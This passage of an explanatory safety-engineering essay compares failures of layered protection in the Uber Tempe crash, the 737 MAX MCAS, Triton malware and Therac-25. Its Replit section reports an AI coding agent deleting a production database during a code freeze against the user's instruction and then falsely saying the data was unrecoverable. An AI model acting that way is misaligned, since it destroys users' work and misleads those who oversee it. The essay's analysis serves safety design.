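| Seconds before impact | Uber's system and the operator | Volvo's systems, if they had been on |
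|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then to "bicycle" | |
| 2.5 | The system predicts that she will stay in the next lane | The warning sounds |
| 1.4 | | Emergency braking begins |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1 | The operator looks up from a phone | |
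| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer | |

Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the system changed its classification of the woman, it also discarded the record of her movement, so it could not work out where she was going. It recognised the emergency 4.4 seconds after first detecting her. (This is slightly less than the 4.7 seconds that Shoker and colleagues give.)

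At that moment the car was about 22 metres away. It could in theory have stopped in 21 metres by using its full braking capacity of about 9 m/s², but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², which would have required 27 metres. The system was also designed not to brake hard if braking would only reduce the severity of a collision. Braking immediately to that limit, with the force increasing at the maximum rate Uber set after the crash, could have reduced the impact speed from 17 m/s to about 10 m/s.

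In Volvo's simulation, emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour). The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the situation on a closed course with a crash dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

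Uber had also weakened the human check. It had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the operator. On this trip, the operator spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It cited research showing that people monitor automation less carefully when it rarely fails.

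### When two controllers share the brakes

Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for not running both systems at once. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent braking commands.

These problems were real, and always obeying the stronger braking command might not have solved them. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's system planned to steer around the woman. Hard braking by a second controller can interfere with such a manoeuvre because braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. Needless braking also risks a collision from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. False braking did not necessarily cause any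 of these, but they show how exposed a test car is to the traffic behind it.

Uber resolved the conflict before testing resumed in December 2018 by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would have priority in which circumstances. Volvo's warning and emergency braking have stayed on during automated driving since then. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour.

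Uber could also have kept just the warning. A warning sends no command to the brakes, so it needs no priority rule, although the radar interference would still have required a solution. In the simulation, the warning sounded when the woman was 50 metres away. At 20 metres per second, the operator would have had about 1.4 seconds to start braking hard and still stop before reaching her.

When an existing safety check interferes with a new system, it is therefore better to postpone the test than to run it without the check. A company that disables an existing safety function needs a replacement that is at least as capable, and the NTSB found that Uber's system fell short of Volvo's in some respects. The same problem will arise when someone connects an AI model to a machine whose existing protection keeps interrupting it. Engineers should decide which controller overrides the other before the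 machine moves near people, as they do when they design the switch in a Simplex system.

### 737 MAX: repeated commands from one sensor

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control function called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of false data from a single sensor, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the aircraft had an improperly calibrated replacement sensor.

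The pilots were the remaining check. Boeing had assumed, in line with US guidance, that they would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The crew faced several alerts at once while MCAS kept activating, and Boeing had not examined repeated false activations. As with the tank valve, limiting each movement gives little protection if the function can act repeatedly.

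An earlier crew felt the continuous stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and used the runaway stabiliser checklist. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the investigators' finding that the aircraft's log did not mention either event, so neither the maintenance staff nor the next crew had this information. Bellamy (2019) notes that the final report lists 89 findings rather than a single cause. The findings include failures in the oversight of certification by Boeing and the US aviation regulator.

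Five months after the first crash, a similar malfunction brought down a second 737 MAX in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, stay off if they disagree, and activate only once per event.

When two sensors disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, but this matters less if doing nothing is safe. Pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so it is sensible to require both sensors to agree before MCAS acts. The same rule would be a poor one for emergency braking, where doing nothing could cause a crash.

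### Triton: a network path to the safety controllers

In 2017, attackers placed malware, later called Triton, on the controllers that ran the safety instrumented system (SIS) of an industrial plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, the attackers reached the controllers through the plant's business and control networks.

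The plant's safety controllers were separate from its ordinary control system, which could protect the plant from many faults in that system. The separation was much less effective against an attacker because the networks formed a path between the two systems. A reliability calculation that considered only component failures could have treated them as independent.

The controllers also had a physical key switch, and according to CISA, the malware could work only if the switch was in program mode. If engineers left the switch in that mode one day in ten, it would still block most accidental changes, but an attacker could wait for a day when the controller was in program mode.

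A safety controller shut the process down, which revealed the intrusion. SecurityWeek reports that experts think the attackers triggered the shutdown by accident. The safe response to a fault therefore worked, but more careful attackers might have left the plant running without working protection.

After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to isolate the safety network and to clean laptops from other networks before connecting them to it. The Centre also advised them to remove and secure the key, and to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in program mode. The alarm helps operators notice if someone has forgotten to turn the key back. In 2022, the FBI warned that safety systems from any supplier remain likely targets.

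### Software agents: an instruction instead of a barrier

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, although the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had told it not to change anything. His instruction was a check only in the model, and the agent still had the access needed to delete the data.

Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production at the time, according to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*. An error during development could therefore affect live data directly. The app was a demonstration, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The agent wrongly said that it could not restore the data, and Lemkin recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025).

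Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating the development and production databases "to prevent this categorically" (quoted in The Stack). The company also improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. According to Tom's Hardware, the code freeze was also supposed to become binding.

Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. However, when a user publishes the app, changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted columns and tables, also apply to the production database. A mistaken deletion by the agent could still reach live data if the user publishes without reviewing the changes. Requiring a person's action before a deletion reaches live data is a large improvement, but it makes the review before publishing a safety check.

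In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which cybersecurity tests lacked the isolation people assumed was in place, and the models' judgement did not make up for its absence.

### Comparing the causes

AECL and Uber knew which protections they were removing. AECL trusted its software to replace them, and Uber relied on an operator. When a check is removed deliberately, engineers can list every hazard it covered and test whether the replacement covers them too. AECL could have repeated the same editing mistakes on the Therac-20 and the new machine and counted how often the old interlocks acted.

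The weakness was a shared sensor at Boeing, a shared database at Replit and a shared network path at the plant that Triton hit. A list of safety functions would not reveal this weakness, because each function may still be present. Engineers have to trace where each layer gets its data, who can change it, and what else uses the same connection.

| Case | Weakness | Protection that remained | What happened to it |
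|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Software replaced independent interlocks | The operator | The screen showed too little radiation |
| Tempe | Factory emergency braking was off | The operator | The operator was looking at a phone |
| 737 MAX | MCAS relied on one sensor | The pilots | They could not manage the repeated activations and alerts |
| Triton | Networks led to the safety controllers | The controllers' response to a fault | It shut the process down |
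| Replit | Testing and production used one database | A backup | It worked, although the agent said it would not |

In the three fatal cases, the designers relied on people to make up for a weak technical layer. Those people had little time or misleading information, and the operator in Tempe was not paying attention. A human supervisor can reasonably check a slow decision, such as whether to publish a database change, but is a poor substitute for a circuit that has to act within a second.

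In the Therac-25 and Replit cases, people also relied on the failing system for information about the failure. The operators in Tyler depended on the machine's own dose display, and Lemkin initially depended on the agent to tell him whether the data was recoverable. To correct a failing system, a person needs information from a source other than the part that failed. For a robot, this source could be a separate camera or a light wired directly to the brake.

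### What case reports cannot show

Eleven Therac-25 machines gave six known overdoses, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of treatments and the number of unrecognised overdoses. The Georgia hospital where the first overdose occurred could not explain the patient's injury, and AECL initially denied that such overdoses were possible. Underreporting was common at the time. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA learned of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

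Even when the number of trips is known, a single crash gives only a rough estimate of the crash rate. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If each trip had the same independent chance of a fatal crash, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would run from about one in 2 million to one in 9,000. It would be more useful to know how often the cars met someone crossing away from a crosswalk and responded correctly. Investigators also study a route because a crash happened there, which makes the route look more dangerous than a randomly chosen one.

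The causes can be uncertain too. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. Nobody established which software errors, if any, caused three of the six overdoses.

Successful checks rarely produce a report. The Chicago fuses protected patients for as long as the hospital used the machine, but the staff saw the blown fuses as a recurring fault. If someone had investigated why they kept blowing, they might have found the bug before the deaths in Tyler. Companies that connect AI models to machines could avoid this mistake by recording the command that preceded every trip and finding out why the model issued it, even when the interlock worked and nobody was hurt.
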